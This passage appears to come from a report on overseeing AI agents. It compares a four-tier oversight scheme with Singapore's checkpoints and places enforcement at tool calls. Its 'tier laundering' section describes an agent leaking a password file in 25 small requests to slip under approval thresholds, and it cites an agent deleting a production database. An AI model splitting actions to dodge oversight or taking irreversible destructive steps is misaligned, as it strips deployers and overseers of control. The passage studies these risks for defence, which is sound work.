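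For the actions it covers, the framework restores some of the safeguards that rules for advice assume. Checkpoints require a person to review an action before it takes effect, and registered identities give investigators a way to trace it to a responsible person or department. Unlike advice, a completed payment can't simply be ignored, so the framework relies on blocking or delaying the worst actions, and it leaves each organisation to decide which those are.

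### Sorting actions into four tiers

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes a more exact method, in which the deployer would sort each action into one of four tiers according to its stakes and how hard it is to reverse. One agent could therefore work under several levels of oversight during a single task.

| Tier | Actions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low stakes and reversible | Log the action and audit periodically |
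| 2 | Medium stakes | Notify a person, who can revoke the action |
| 3 | High stakes or hard to reverse | Obtain a person's approval first |
| 4 | Catastrophic or irreversible | Forbid it, or require several people to authorise it |

Irreversibility can't be enough on its own for tier 4. Bahidika describes email as intrinsically irreversible, yet puts sending non-critical email in tier 2.

The next table applies the tiers to three calls from earlier cases and compares them with Singapore's checkpoints.

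| Call | Likely tier | Singapore's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the shop's own documents | 1 | None |
| Refund of 120 dollars | 3 by default; lower if the deployer permits small refunds | Yes, unless the deployer exempts small payments |
| Immediate deletion of a production database | 4 | Yes |

The search gets the least oversight, although it caused the mistaken refund by returning the FAQ. The tiers measure only a call's direct effects, so they don't reflect how much a later payment depends on a harmless-looking search. A web search that sends a customer's name and illness to an outside company belongs in at least tier 3, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

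Tier 2 would be a sensible compromise for the refund, but Bahidika would send the notification to the user, who in this case is the customer and gains from the mistake. The shop should instead notify an employee and hold the money long enough for the employee to act.

At the time of the PocketOS incident, the same deletion could have been in tier 4 if made through Railway's API but tier 3 if made through its dashboard, because the dashboard delayed deletions. The deployer therefore has to check each connected service before assigning a tier.

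Bahidika also proposes how to divide responsibility, which Singapore's framework leaves open. Each party would be responsible in proportion to its control, and the deployer would usually bear the cost of failures nobody could have foreseen, because it is best placed to insure against them. In an example much like the shop's, an assistant wrongly pays a small refund. Bahidika holds the deployer mainly responsible because it set the limit, the developer partly responsible and the customer not at all.

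### Small actions that add up

An agent can also do serious harm through a series of minor actions, which Bahidika calls *tier laundering*. For example, it might read a file of passwords and send the contents out in 25 small requests, none of which needs approval by itself. The proposed remedy calculates the tier of each new action a from its recent history:

$$t(a) = \max(t_{\text{base}},\ t_{\text{pattern}},\ t_{\text{total}})$$

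An action's final tier is the highest of three terms. The first is the action's ordinary tier. The second is the tier of any known harmful sequence that the agent's recent actions match. The third rises to tier 3 when a running total, such as the number of records changed, passes a limit.

These totals cover a single session, so they would miss the shop's series of wrong refunds if each customer started a new session. The shop would need a daily total across all customers. With a daily limit of 1,200 dollars, the eleventh refund of 120 dollars would go to an employee, who might then discover the FAQ. Bahidika has not tested the method.

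The paper applies the tiers to 177 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and puts 41 of them in tier 4. This pilot is poor evidence that the tiers would have prevented harm. It uses the system's autonomy in place of reversibility and estimates the stakes from the harm that occurred, so every incident with tangible harm falls into tier 4. A deployer, however, has to choose a tier before knowing the outcome.

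In 15 of the 41 incidents, the system had low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person approving each consequential action. If the database's labels match that definition, approval failed to prevent the harm in all 15. A later part of the analysis moves these incidents to tier 2, where the systems would have less oversight than they already had.

### Enforcement at the tool call

A tier has an effect only if the runtime enforces it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system may read, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The book places enforcement at the tool call and, for retrieval, applies access control to each document.

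Neither control would have stopped the mistaken refund by itself. The check on the tool call would have had to include the 30-day limit, and a permission on the FAQ would have made no difference because the shop's system was allowed to read it.

The general laws discussed so far do not seem to require a check at either point. Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR mentions tool calls or document retrieval, and an organisation could comply with both in other ways.

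Some older rules for particular industries already require checks that cover an agent's tool calls and retrieval, so the claim is too strong if applied to all law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching an exchange if they exceed preset credit limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker still has to check an order that an agent places through a tool call. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to restrict electronic patient records to people and "software programs" with access rights, so a search component that reads those records needs such rights too.

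Neither rule would cover the shop's refund, but the market access rule shows what a binding version of action control can look like. It generally requires the broker to keep the checks under its own control and its chief executive to certify them every year. In 2013 Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges under the rule, after its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.
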